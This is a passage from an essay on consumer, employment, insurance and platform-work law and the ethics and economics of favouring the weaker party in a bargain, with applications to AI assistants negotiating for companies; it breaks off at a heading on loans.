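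Judge Danaher dissented. He thought Williams seemed to have understood her position exactly, and that people on low incomes may need credit they can get only from stores that charge for the risk. He also doubted that courts should supervise how people on welfare spend their money, since someone might use a washing machine, for example, to earn an income.

A judge can help only after someone challenges a term, and by then many people will have paid or given up their claims without knowing that they could challenge it. Directive 93/13 partly addresses this by requiring EU countries to let consumer organisations challenge standard terms for everyone at once. An AI assistant could also help by telling its user, before they comply with a term, that it may not be enforceable.

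### Advice and time to think

Disputes are hard to settle if employees cannot give up their rights. An employee who may have been dismissed unfairly might sensibly prefer £5,000 now to a tribunal hearing next year, but no employer would pay if the employee could take the money and still bring the claim. The UK's Employment Rights Act therefore allows a written settlement agreement if an independent adviser has explained its terms and effect to the employee. The adviser must be a lawyer or a certified adviser from a trade union or advice centre, must have insurance against giving bad advice, and cannot be acting for the employer in the matter. The agreement must also identify the adviser.

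These conditions rule out the employer's AI assistant, however fairly it explains the terms. They also rule out the employee's assistant, since it belongs to none of the permitted groups of advisers. It could still help the employee prepare to meet the adviser, for instance by estimating what the claim is worth.

US law on age discrimination relies more on giving workers time to decide. Under the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990, an employer that wants a worker aged 40 or over to give up an age claim must advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer. The worker gets at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 if it is part of a group redundancy programme, and another seven days after signing to change their mind. Workers may choose to sign before the 21 days are up, but nobody can shorten the seven days. The employer must also pay something beyond what it already owed the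 worker.

In *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998), an employee had only 14 days to consider her severance offer and no time to revoke her acceptance. The Supreme Court let her bring her age discrimination claim even though she had kept the severance money. An employer that rushes a worker can therefore pay for a release that does not protect it from such a claim.

The British and American rules help with different weaknesses. A pause helps someone who signed under pressure but does little for someone who cannot tell whether the offer is fair. Advice solves that problem if the worker can get it. The American rule requires only that the employer recommend a lawyer, which may not help a worker who cannot afford one. British employers usually contribute to the adviser's fee, though the Act does not require it.

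Consumers seldom get this kind of help from outsiders. Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* traces the gap in American law to the 1930s, when Congress strengthened trade unions to help workers and stockbrokers to help investors, but paid no attention to who might help consumers. Later laws partly filled the gap. For example, a bank that issues a credit card must let customers dispute a charge for defective goods and must then investigate. It may withhold the money from the shop in the meantime. The customer only has to complain, and the burden of the dispute shifts to a bank that handles thousands of them.

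### Platform workers and their automated managers

Most of these employment rights depend on a person's legal status, which an employer may try to settle by writing the contract in its own favour. Uber's contracts described its London drivers as independent businesses and Uber as their booking agent. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that judges should start from the purpose of employment legislation, not the written contract. Otherwise the company that drafts the contract could decide whether the law protects the people who sign it.

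The court looked at how much control Uber had. Uber set the fares, imposed the contract terms, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, and minimised contact between drivers and passengers. The drivers were therefore "workers", which entitled them to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Their working time included the periods when they were logged in to the app in their area and ready to accept trips.

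The drivers had to go to court to get this result. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) makes such cases easier to win. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a person's work, the law presumes an employment relationship, and the platform must prove otherwise. The presumption does not automatically extend to tax or social security cases. For people already working through a platform, it covers only the period from 2 December 2026.

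The directive also limits what software may do to workers. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to predict whether the worker will exercise rights such as joining a strike. It must disclose the main parameters behind its automated decisions. Only a human may suspend a worker or close an account, and the worker must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. Most of these limits also protect people who really are self-employed.

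Such rules matter because automated systems often penalise people wrongly. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third had lost access to an app at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared.

The directive would also apply to many AI negotiators. Its definition of an automated decision-making system covers any system that makes or supports decisions about a worker's earnings, including the price of individual tasks. An assistant that haggles with couriers over the fee for each delivery seems to fit it. The platform would then have to tell couriers what determines its offers, and the assistant could not offer less to a courier who sounded desperate.

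However, couriers in most of the EU do not have these protections yet. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver, reported in Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed only three countries that had adopted the directive, omitting Lithuania, and counted eight that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively".

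The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Until Germany passes a law, a courier in Berlin cannot use the new presumption against a platform, although German courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Stawiska reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) that unions fear some countries will weaken their existing labour laws when they implement the directive. The directive does not allow governments to use it to justify lowering protection.

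In Germany, food delivery companies can also get around the presumption by hiring couriers through subcontractors (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). The directive requires equal protection for these couriers, but the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, wants to make platforms employ them directly. Older laws already have some force. In August 2026, before the directive's deadline, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

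### When the stronger party must protect the weaker one

Insurance is unusual because the customer pays first and the insurer performs later, when the customer may badly need the money. An insurer that wrongly refuses a £9,000 claim might eventually have to pay the £9,000, plus interest and costs. If it risks nothing worse, and many policyholders give up, refusing valid claims can be profitable.

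American courts responded by making insurers liable for handling claims in bad faith. In *Gruenberg v. Aetna* (1973), a restaurant owner whose building had burned down said his insurers had encouraged a false arson charge against him. While the charge was pending, he refused to let them question him under oath, and they used the refusal as a reason not to pay. The California Supreme Court held that insurers owe policyholders a duty of good faith, and that if an insurer unreasonably refuses to pay, the policyholder can recover damages, including for distress, on top of the claim itself. An insurer can still contest a claim it honestly and reasonably doubts.

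Regulators have made the duty more specific. California requires insurers to tell policyholders about all benefits, coverage and time limits that may apply to their claim. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, and to give policyholders reasonable guidance in making them. In California, an insurer's assistant that had information about the hotel would therefore have to mention it, and a British insurer would find its assistant's silence hard to defend. The insurer's legal duty thus includes telling the other party about rights it is missing, which would be fairly generous in an ordinary negotiation.

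The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016 requires anyone who sells insurance, including an insurer's own sales staff and independent brokers, to act honestly, fairly and professionally in the customer's best interests. Sellers must find out what the customer needs and propose only policies that fit, and the company may not set pay or sales targets that would encourage staff to recommend a worse product. The directive excludes an insurer's own management of claims, however, so it would govern an assistant when it sold the kitchen policy but not when it settled the claim.

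The FCA's Consumer Duty covers banking, credit and investments as well as insurance, and has applied to products on sale since July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. A product's price must be reasonable compared with its benefits, so the duty covers how the surplus is divided, which the test in Directive 93/13 mostly does not. Firms must also consider customers whose circumstances make them vulnerable, such as recently bereaved people.

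Even so, the Consumer Duty does not make the firm the customer's representative. The FCA says the duty does not turn firms into fiduciaries, who would owe the customer loyalty. A bank may still make a profit on a loan and does not have to recommend a cheaper one from a competitor. Customers cannot sue over a breach of the duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the FCA can fine the firm.

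The table groups these tools by who provides most of the protection and lists what each requires of the person or AI assistant acting for the stronger side.

| Who protects | Main tools | What the stronger side's representative has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Withdrawal periods, minimum employment rights, the 2012 disclosure rules | Respect the fixed rights, tell buyers about withdrawal and ask applicants clear questions |
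| Court | Unfair-terms test, reading doubt against the drafter, reasonable expectations, unconscionability, *Uber v Aslam* | Usually nothing during the bargaining, though a one-sided term may fail later |
| Outsider | Advice on UK settlements, the lawyer a US worker may consult, card issuers | Leave time for the outsider's help and, for US age claims, recommend a lawyer in writing |
| Stronger party | Good-faith claims handling, the best-interests rule, the Consumer Duty, human review on platforms | Take the weaker party's interests into account while working for the company |

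The law therefore rarely requires the stronger side's representative to protect the other side. A furniture salesman did not have to warn Williams about the repayment clause, and an employer's lawyer does not have to say that a settlement offer is low. The main qualification outside finance is that traders and employers often have to disclose particular facts, such as the right to withdraw. A company can meet a disclosure duty with a standard notice, whereas acting in a customer's best interests requires knowing something about the customer and judging what would be good for them.

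The claim is wrong for insurance and British retail finance, at least as it applies to the company. This may be because their products are hard to judge before something goes wrong, customers stay with the same firm for years, and a specialist regulator already supervises the firms. None of this is true of a local shop selling sofas, so insurance law alone does not establish that every shop's AI assistant should act in the buyer's best interests.

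The duties also usually fall on the company rather than the individual who represents it. In *Keodalah v. Allstate* (2019), an injured driver sued both Allstate and the employee who had handled his claim. Allstate had offered him at most $5,000, and a jury later put his losses at more than $100,000. The Washington Supreme Court held that he could not sue the employee under the state's insurance good-faith statute, though insurers remain liable for bad faith.

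An AI assistant is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so the same duties would fall on the insurer that deploys it. This removes much of the apparent conflict of loyalty. If the law already requires the insurer to tell policyholders about their cover, an assistant that mentions the hotel cover makes the insurer pay more on the claim but keeps it from breaking the law.

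## What moral reasons are there for and against favouring the weaker party?

Outside insurance and British retail finance, the law mostly lets the stronger side's representative bargain as hard as it likes, provided it doesn't lie. Whether an AI assistant should hold back anyway is a moral question. Philosophers and legal theorists have defended favouring the weaker party on the grounds that exploitation is wrong, that people owe protection to those who depend on them, and that the rules of exchange should themselves be fair. These arguments face different objections and support different kinds of help.

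### Unfair deals that benefit both sides

A hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) uses this case to show why exploitation is puzzling. The hiker lives and the seller makes money, so both gain, yet most people think the seller did something wrong. Alan Wertheimer, a philosopher whose 1996 book shaped the modern debate, offered an explanation that runs roughly as follows:

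1. It is wrong to take unfair advantage of people, even in a deal that leaves them better off than no deal.
2. The fair price is the one that a competitive market would produce if both sides were informed and neither was under undue pressure.
3. A negotiator who uses the other side's ignorance or desperation to beat that price takes unfair advantage, and so acts wrongly.

Wertheimer's standard is a market price, not an equal split of the surplus. Suppose the hiker values staying alive at $1 million and the water costs the seller almost nothing. The hiker then gets 99.9% of the surplus. If a lopsided split made a deal exploitative, the hiker would be exploiting the seller. In the seventeenth century, John Locke similarly thought that a merchant could charge the higher going price for corn in a port close to famine, but could not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for a £100 anchor.

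Equal splits may therefore be the wrong aim for an assistant. The flooded kitchen claim has no market price, but the policy sets a comparable standard of £9,000. An equal split gave the policyholder £7,000, which is £2,000 too little.

Kuyumcuoğlu points out in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that the market standard compares only the terms of the transaction and ignores how well off the parties are. The philosopher Ruth Sample finds it too conservative because she thinks people can exploit others by profiting from their unmet basic needs, and a competitive wage may be too low to live on. Critics have also argued that the standard may condemn too much. People who forget their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and students pay universities for knowledge they lack, without anyone wronging them. How much pressure a person is under, and where it came from, also seem to matter.

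A more basic objection is the non-worseness claim. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Matt Zwolinski (2008) disputes the common belief that it is immoral to sell generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. The sellers had every right to stay at home, and nobody blames the people who did. Buyers would rather have an expensive generator than none. If staying at home is permissible and selling is better for everyone involved, it is hard to see how selling could be morally worse. In *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice*, Zwolinski (2009) adds that this makes the sellers' conduct permissible without making them virtuous.

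One response is to accept the non-worseness claim but draw the opposite lesson. *Exploitation, Social Justice* raises the possibility that neglect is worse than people think. Another response is to deny that freedom to refuse a deal includes freedom to make an unfair one. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) argues that factory owners must pay a non-exploitative wage even though they did not have to hire anyone. The non-worseness claim compares an unfair wage with no job, but an owner who can afford to pay more could also offer a fair wage.

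In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci argues that a wage offer can be wrong even if outsiders should allow it. An owner might offer a wage that doesn't cover a worker's basic needs, though paying more would take only a small part of the profit. If the job is still the best the worker can find, blocking the offer would hurt the worker. An employer's AI assistant may therefore leave the worker with nothing if it refuses to conclude such a contract, but not if it gets the employer to pay more.

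The non-worseness claim also applies only where the stronger party has a right not to deal at all. A shop selling a sofa and an employer choosing whom to hire have that right, but an insurer settling a claim does not, because it has already taken the premium. The best-known defence of hard bargaining therefore does not apply to the flooded kitchen case.

### Depending on someone else's choices

Most people think they owe more to family, friends and clients than to strangers. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Robert Goodin argues that these special responsibilities arise because the other person depends on us. He rejects the usual explanation, set out in *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, that people take on such responsibilities voluntarily, as they do when they make a promise or sign a contract. In his view, doctors have strong duties to patients because the patients' health depends on what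 the doctors do. *Professional Responsibilities* describes how he extends the point to lawyers and teachers.

He derives a general principle from this. As *The Vulnerability Principle* states it, people have special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable to their choices. If that is right, the responsibility extends beyond people with whom one has an agreement, and a company's assistant may owe protection to a counterparty it doesn't represent.

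The claim is stronger when the weaker party has fewer alternatives. A policyholder with a flooded kitchen depends heavily on the insurer because only the insurer can pay for it, while a shopper who dislikes one store's terms for a sofa can try another store. The person most dependent on an assistant is often its principal, who may not see what it says or which offers it turns down. Goodin's argument therefore mainly supports loyalty to the principal when an assistant acts for a tenant or a job applicant. It gives less guidance when a small business relies on an assistant to collect a debt from an even poorer customer.

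Goodin holds that the source of the vulnerability makes no difference. One objection to his view is that it creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. If sellers had to be lenient with buyers in trouble, a tenant could gamble the rent money and rely on the landlord's leniency. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a compromise: a seller may charge more to someone whose own choices caused the trouble, but only up to a limit. For example, a rescuer might charge a careless sailor for fuel and time, but not demand the sailor's house.

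### Paternalism and refusing to help

A second objection to protecting people is that it treats competent adults as unable to run their own lives. Judge Danaher raised it in the Walker-Thomas furniture case, when he suggested that Williams had understood her position. In 2000, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave the most discussed reply, defending courts that refuse to enforce grossly one-sided contracts. In *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability*, Spector (2006) sets out her reply in detail before criticising it.

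Shiffrin defines paternalism as substituting one's own judgment for another person's, on matters that are that person's business, because one thinks one's own judgment is better. By this definition, an insurer's assistant would act paternalistically if it blocked a settlement because it considered the policyholder foolish, but not if it mentioned the hotel cover, since the policyholder would still decide what to claim.

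Not every refusal is paternalistic, however. Shiffrin says she could decline to buy cigarettes for a smoker because she does not want to contribute to an addiction. This is a decision about her own conduct, and it holds even if someone else will buy the cigarettes instead. She also imagines that A and B ask C to help with a deal that C thinks is unfair to B. C is being paternalistic if C believes that helping would be permissible but refuses in order to protect B, but not if C refuses because C does not want to take part in exploiting B. Courts can likewise decline to enforce an exploitative contract because they do not want to take part in the exploitation.

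An AI intermediary's developer or deployer could also have a moral reason to refuse to help with harsh terms. A company may not want its product to draft a lender's harshest repayment clause, even if the borrower would accept it. But Shiffrin, in a passage that *Exploitation, Social Justice* quotes, recognises that in closely connected societies, respect for autonomy sometimes requires helping with choices one disagrees with. A person who can easily use another assistant, or sign the contract without one, loses little from a refusal, but someone who cannot manage the paperwork alone may be unable to make the contract at all.

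Spector makes two criticisms that bear on assistants. The first is that Shiffrin's argument justifies only refusals. It can support a judge who declines to enforce a contract, but not one who rewrites the price, because that decision belongs to the parties. It would also not justify an assistant in imposing a fairer price on two people who had both agreed to another one. The second criticism is that free and informed consent normally removes the unfairness, so there is no exploitation to avoid.

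The hiker knowingly agreed to pay $1,000, which seems to be a counterexample to the second criticism. Spector could answer that the consent was not free, because he counts necessity, along with fraud and coercion, among the defects that can spoil an agreement. That answer depends on which pressures count as necessity. The hiker's thirst presumably does and a forgotten lunch does not, but an overdue rent payment is harder to classify.

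### Whether fairness belongs in the rules

The law professor Anthony Kronman made the distributive argument in a 1980 article, *Contract Law and Distributive Justice*. Nearly everyone agrees that contracts should bind only people who enter them voluntarily. But almost every bargain involves some advantage, such as better information, more money or more confidence in negotiating, and a law that cancelled all such bargains would leave hardly any contracts in force. Someone therefore has to decide which advantages people may use. Kronman argued that liberty cannot settle this, because the parties disagree about what each person's liberty includes. A buyer who recognises a rare bicycle at a jumble sale claims the freedom to keep quiet, while the seller claims freedom from being treated that way. Choosing between them means deciding how exchange should distribute its benefits, so contract rules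 need a principle of fairness.

Kronman himself proposed that the law should permit a type of advantage-taking only if it makes the people on the losing side better off in the long run. The bicycle expert may pass this test, because if experts could not profit from what they know, fewer people would become experts and more rare bicycles would end up as scrap. A seller who lies about a cracked frame clearly fails it.

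Some economists have argued that governments should help poorer people through taxes and spending, not through legal rules. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, consider high earners who pay 30% income tax. If a legal rule transfers another 1% of their income to the poor, they lose 31% of each extra dollar, so the rule discourages work as much as a 31% tax would. But the rule also distorts the activity it governs, so the tax can redistribute the same amount with less distortion.

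Their longer example concerns an activity that sometimes causes accidents. Under the efficient rule, accidents and precautions cost each person $1,000 on average. A redistributive rule changes this to:

cost per person = $500 + 1.5% of income

Under the redistributive rule, the poorest people save $500, and those who earn $100,000 pay $1,000 more. If incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, the average cost is $1,250, which is $250 more than under the efficient rule. That $250 is wasted because the rich take too many precautions and the poor too few. Suppose the income tax is 20% of everything above $10,000, with payments to people below that level, so that someone with no income receives $2,000. The government could restore the efficient accident rule, raise the tax rate to 21.5%, and increase the payment to someone with no income to $2,500. Everyone would have as much as under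 the redistributive rule, and the government would have $250 per person left over.

Kronman had argued that both methods are costly and that lawmakers should compare them case by case. Kaplow and Shavell answer with an example in which both methods weaken work incentives equally, but the legal rule has an additional cost with no matching benefit. They also expect prices to adjust when a rule favours one side of a contract, cancelling much of the redistribution. Moreover, the party that a rule favours is not always the poorer one. *Revisiting the Roles of Legal Rules* mentions a further objection, that judges are not competent to decide how to redistribute. An AI assistant may know even less than a judge about the two sides' finances.

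Taxes are less useful against unfairness within a particular deal. Two people may earn the same, while one pays £300 more for the same insurance because she bargains badly. The tax office can see their incomes but not how they bargained. Kaplow and Shavell limit their argument to the overall distribution of income and set aside what anyone deserves. Their objection is therefore a good reason for an assistant not to favour people simply because they are poor, but not a reason to let a chandler charge £5,000 for the anchor.

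Some people defend redistributive legal rules because they think legislatures tax too little. Kaplow and Shavell reply that this defence raises questions about the role of courts in a democracy, which they do not try to answer. The same questions are more awkward for a private developer, which has no public mandate to decide how much money should move from one group to another.

### What an advocate may do for a client

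A company's assistant could also be defended on the ground that bargaining for one side is its job. Philosophers who write about role morality ask whether a professional may do things for a client that would be wrong in private life. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum uses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, as an extreme case. Sanson served Louis XVI and later beheaded him for the revolutionaries, and he could say under both regimes that he was only doing his job.

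Applbaum is sceptical of such defences. A lawyer who leads a jury to believe something false may call it zealous advocacy, but the lawyer has still deceived the jury, because a profession's new description of an act doesn't make the old one untrue. To justify the act, the lawyer has to show that the people subjected to it have good reason to accept the whole practice, much as a boxer has reason to accept being hit.

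Applied to bargaining, that justification would allow each advocate to leave the other side's interests to the other advocate. When both sides have capable advocates, the contest between them tends to produce reasonable deals, but it works only if each advocate presses one side's case.

The first step fails if only one side has a capable advocate. A customer who haggles alone with an insurer's assistant has not benefited from a contest between equals, so they have little reason to accept the rules of such a contest. A customer with a weak agent is in a similar position and, like the participants in Project Deal, may barely notice the disadvantage. If the defence depends on a balance between advocates, it is weakest when the assistant has the greatest advantage.

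Losing this defence doesn't oblige the assistant to become the customer's advocate. Role morality matters only for conduct that would be wrong without the role. Someone selling a snowboard privately may ask a high price and keep quiet about the lowest they would take, so an assistant needs no special permission to do the same. It does need permission to mislead a buyer or to profit from a mistake it has noticed, and its role can't give that permission when there is no contest. The assistant should therefore meet the standards of a decent private seller, who is fairly free to set the price but must be scrupulously honest.

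### A desperate seller and a careless buyer

Suppose thieves have taken everything from a traveller's hotel room except her phone. She could sell the phone for $600 if she had a week, but she needs money tonight and would accept as little as $100. She has found one buyer, who would pay up to $500 and whose AI assistant could close the deal at $120. If several buyers were competing tonight, they would bid about $450. She understands all of this. The example is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia, with different figures.

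More information or a better agent would not help her, because she has no other buyer. Refusing the deal would leave her stranded. Of the ways an intermediary could favour her, only getting her a higher price would do much good. By Wertheimer's standard the price should be about $450, since anything less exploits her emergency, whereas an equal split of the surplus gives $300. On Goodin's view the buyer also owes her something because she depends on him entirely, though the principle doesn't give a figure. Zwolinski could reply that the buyer might have gone to bed instead, and that $120 is better than nothing.

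Some philosophers would ask how she came to need the money. Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation requires an earlier injustice that shifts the gains from one party to the other. The burglary counts as such an injustice, even though the buyer had no part in it. If she had lost her money at a casino instead, Steiner would not consider the same $120 deal exploitative, but Goodin still could. An assistant that reads only a few messages about a phone can seldom tell how she lost her money.

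The case for paying the seller more is fairly strong here, but the money is the buyer's. Without an assistant, he would have had to decide whether to pay more than the lowest price she would accept. Using an assistant does not obviously relieve him of that decision or transfer it to the software.

In the second case, a retired boatbuilder with modest savings is selling a yacht for $2 million to a wealthy buyer. The buyer has misread the contract and thinks the price includes a mooring that costs $60,000. The yacht is worth $2.03 million to her with the mooring but $1.97 million without it, so she is about to lose $30,000. The boatbuilder's assistant can tell from her messages that she has misunderstood.

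Here the weaker party, the buyer, is the richer one. Arguments based on need give her no claim, and correcting her mistake may move money from a poorer person to a richer one. The exploitation argument still clearly applies, because Wertheimer's test does not depend on wealth and rules out profiting from a flaw in someone's decision-making. The non-worseness claim does not help the seller, as it covers only deals that benefit both sides. Correcting the buyer is not paternalistic either, since she can still buy the yacht. Kronman's test also supports correcting her. If sellers could exploit mistakes they had noticed, people who misread contracts would gain nothing in the long run, and everyone would have to spend more on lawyers.

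The best argument for the assistant staying silent is that she could easily have afforded a lawyer. That argument would be stronger if the assistant had to search for her mistake, but it has already seen the mistake and can correct it in one sentence. The boatbuilder may lose the sale at $2 million, but only if that sale depended on her error.

### One policy across many bargains

Most of this literature is about people who make one deal at a time, whereas an AI model repeats its choices across many deals. *Claude's Constitution* notes that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound, and it treats the model's responses as more like policies than individual decisions. A rule about known mistakes would therefore apply to boatbuilders, supermarkets and banks alike.

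In his own theory, Spector asks which contract rules of this general kind people would choose without knowing which side of future bargains they would be on. He answers that they would want protection against defects in how a contract comes about, such as deception or misunderstanding. One-sided terms would count only as evidence of such a defect. Under a policy on that model, an AI intermediary would correct the yacht buyer in every similar case. It would help the traveller only if her emergency counted as a defect in her consent, and Kronman thought no one could decide whether it did without a view about fairness.

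A company that handles many transactions may also lose an excuse for unfair ones. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that many ordinary deals are unfair, but that people usually cannot tell which side is gaining too much and so do not deserve blame. He calls a deal exploitative only if the person who gains unfairly believes, or should have realised, that the gain wrongs the other side. A private buyer may not know what a used phone is worth, but a company whose assistant has handled thousands of similar sales would find that harder to claim.

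## Do protective rules help the people they protect?

A rule that favours the weaker party may not help them for long. A company that has to pay or promise more can raise its prices, cut pay, or stop dealing with the people the rule protects. Economists call the share of the cost that the protected group bears through higher prices or lower pay "pass-through". Estimates range from about zero for limits on American credit card fees to about 100% for compulsory maternity cover. When a cap on loan rates left lenders no other charge to raise, many stopped making small loans.

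### What buyers get for a higher price

The standard analysis comes from the law professor Richard Craswell, in *Passing on the Costs of Legal Rules* (1991). Suppose the law requires a warranty that costs sellers $10 per sale. In a competitive market, sellers earn only enough to stay in business, so the price rises by $10. What each buyer gains is:

gain = value of the warranty to the buyer − rise in price

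A buyer who values the warranty at $15 gains $5, and one who values it at $6 loses $4. Buyers gain on average if more than four in nine value it at $15. But if the poorest buyers would rather have the cash, the rule hurts the people it was probably meant to help.

A price rise therefore does not prove that a rule has failed. Craswell, in *Promises and prices*, criticises judges who assume that it does. Buyers may be glad to pay for more reliable goods, or for insurance they can't get elsewhere. He also describes an exception in which prices would not rise, though nobody has confirmed a real case. The buyers closest to walking away would have to see no value in the protection, and sellers would have to be unable to leave the market or sell less.

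If buyers are well informed, however, a competitive market should need no such rule. Craswell (1995) explains in *Freedom of Contract* that these buyers compare the "total price" of a product, including the risks the contract leaves with them. A seller could add the warranty, charge $10 more, and attract everyone who values it at $15, while buyers who value it at $6 chose a cheaper version without it. Making the warranty compulsory would then do nothing for the first group and leave each buyer in the second group $4 worse off.

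### Unread terms and powerful sellers

The case for the rule is stronger if buyers don't read the contract. A seller who adds the warranty then has to charge $10 more for what looks like the same product, and loses customers. So sellers leave it out, even if every buyer would value it at $15. In that case, a compulsory warranty would make each buyer $5 better off. Craswell points out that this can happen even with many competing sellers.

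Craswell thinks monopoly is a much less likely cause of bad terms. If leaving out the warranty saves a monopolist $10 but makes the product worth $15 less to buyers who have read the contract, the monopolist earns more by including the warranty and charging for it. He cites a study that found no appreciable difference between warranties in monopolised and other markets.

Market power does affect who pays for a rule. Consider a single seller with a constant cost per item, whose sales fall in a straight line as its price rises. It passes on half of any increase in its costs, and captures half of any increase in what buyers are willing to pay:

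rise in price = (cost of the warranty + value that buyers see in it) ÷ 2

If buyers don't notice the warranty, the second number in the brackets is zero, but they still benefit when the product breaks.

| Market | Rise in price | Result if the warranty is worth $15 | Result if it is worth $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers | $10 | Gain of $5 | Loss of $4 |
| One seller, buyers notice the warranty | $12.50 if worth $15, $8 if worth $6 | Gain of $2.50 | Loss of $2 |
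| One seller, buyers don't notice it | $5 | Gain of $10 | Gain of $1 |

Protective rules help buyers most when the seller has profits to give up and can't charge for the protection because nobody notices it. In *An Inframarginalist Argument for Mandating the Use of Pro-Consumer Boilerplate*, Woodcock (2025) defends compulsory pro-consumer terms partly by arguing that the law can divide such profits more fairly than an unregulated market does.

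The even split in this example depends on the straight line. Real buyers also differ in how many sellers they consider, and *Pass-Through with Price Dispersion* (2026) shows that those who buy at low prices face different pass-through from those who buy at high ones. A shopper whose agent compares twenty sellers may therefore bear a different share of a rule's cost from one who uses the nearest shop.

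Buyers may also not know about a right after the law has granted it. Baumann, Friehe and Wenzel (2021), in *Imperfect Information About Consumer Rights*, cite a 2010 survey in which only 60% of EU consumers knew they could return something bought online, by post or by phone. Only 40% knew that they were entitled to a free repair or replacement if a fridge broke down after 18 months. In their model, competing sellers must repair faulty goods for free, but only buyers who know this ask them to:

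price = cost of production + share of buyers who know × average repair cost

If an item costs $100 to make, repairs average $10 per item, and 40% of buyers know they have a right to free repairs, the price is $104. Informed buyers get $10 worth of repairs for $4. The others pay the extra $4 and also pay for their own repairs. If everyone knew about the right, the price would rise to $110 and this transfer from uninformed to informed buyers would end.

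Informing only some of the remaining buyers can backfire, because the price rises for those who remain uninformed. They may then switch to a needlessly sturdy product to avoid repair bills they would never have had to pay. If the sturdy version costs $16 more to make, they switch once 60% of buyers are informed.

### Credit card fees that banks did not recover

*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) provides the strongest evidence that protection can work. The American CARD Act of 2009 required banks to get customers' agreement before charging them fees for exceeding their credit limit. It also cut the usual late fee from $40 to $25. The Act covered consumer credit cards but not small business cards, although banks assess applicants for both in much the same way. The paper therefore compares the two types before and after the change, using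 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks.

Before the limits, customers with credit scores below 660 paid fees equal to 14.7% of their average balance each year. The Act reduced this by 5.3 percentage points, or about $58 per account. Customers with better scores saved about $8. The whole market saved an estimated $11.9 billion a year.

The banks do not seem to have recovered the money through interest. The best estimate is that they recovered about none of it this way, though the data can only rule out a recovery of more than 61%. Credit limits did not fall measurably, and most of the lost revenue came from banks allowing the same overspending without charging for it. The number of new accounts varied too much to show whether banks had become choosier, and the study followed the market for only about two years after the limits took effect.

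Agarwal and colleagues argue that fee limits can lower total costs only if competition is imperfect and customers partly overlook the fees, as in the bottom row of the table. They also cite research finding that banks recovered about 30% of the revenue they lost to a cap on the fees shops pay them for debit card purchases.

The CARD Act also required monthly statements to show how much a customer would need to pay each month to clear the debt in three years. The share of customers paying about that amount rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. This saved at most $57 million a year in interest, less than half a percent of what the fee limits saved. Many people who bank online may never have seen the notice. An assistant that gives its user this figure while they are deciding how much to pay might do better, but this study can't show that.

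### Maternity cover that women paid for

Before the late 1970s, many American employers' health plans paid less for childbirth than for comparable illnesses, or nothing. Between 1975 and 1979, 23 states banned the practice. Adding maternity benefits to a family policy cost about 4.6% of the pay of a married woman in her twenties. *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits* (Gruber, 1994) examines who bore that cost.

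Gruber compared Illinois, New Jersey and New York, which had passed such laws, with five states that had not. The wages of married women aged 20 to 40 fell by 3.4% in the three states with the laws and rose by 2.8% in the other five, a gap of 6.2 points. To check whether a weaker economy in the three states explained part of that gap, he made the same comparison for single men aged 20 to 40 and for everyone over 40, whom the laws did not directly affect, and found a gap of 0.8 points. Subtracting this leaves a fall of 5.4% that the laws may have caused. After he adjusted for education, industry and other differences, the fall was 4.3%, roughly the whole cost of the cover.

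Whether the laws succeeded depends on their purpose. An insurer that offers generous maternity cover when others don't may attract mainly people who plan to have children, which makes the cover expensive or unavailable. A law requiring every plan to include the cover can solve this problem, and women who value it at its full cost lose nothing by paying for it. But if the laws were meant to move money from employers to women, they failed, because the full cost was passed on to women.

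Minimum wages, union agreements or laws against discrimination can prevent pay from falling. An employer may then avoid hiring the people whom the rule makes more expensive. Gruber found some sign of this. The probability of having a job fell by about 2.4 percentage points across all the groups that the laws affected, including single women and married men, although longer hours for those in work offset most of the drop.

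Protection can also draw people into work. Ruhm (1998) studied rights to paid parental leave in nine European countries between 1969 and 1993, using men as a comparison group. Women's employment rose with these rights, but long periods of leave were associated with lower pay relative to men's. As in Gruber's study, the women who gained the right seem to have paid for at least part of it.

### Loans that lenders stopped making

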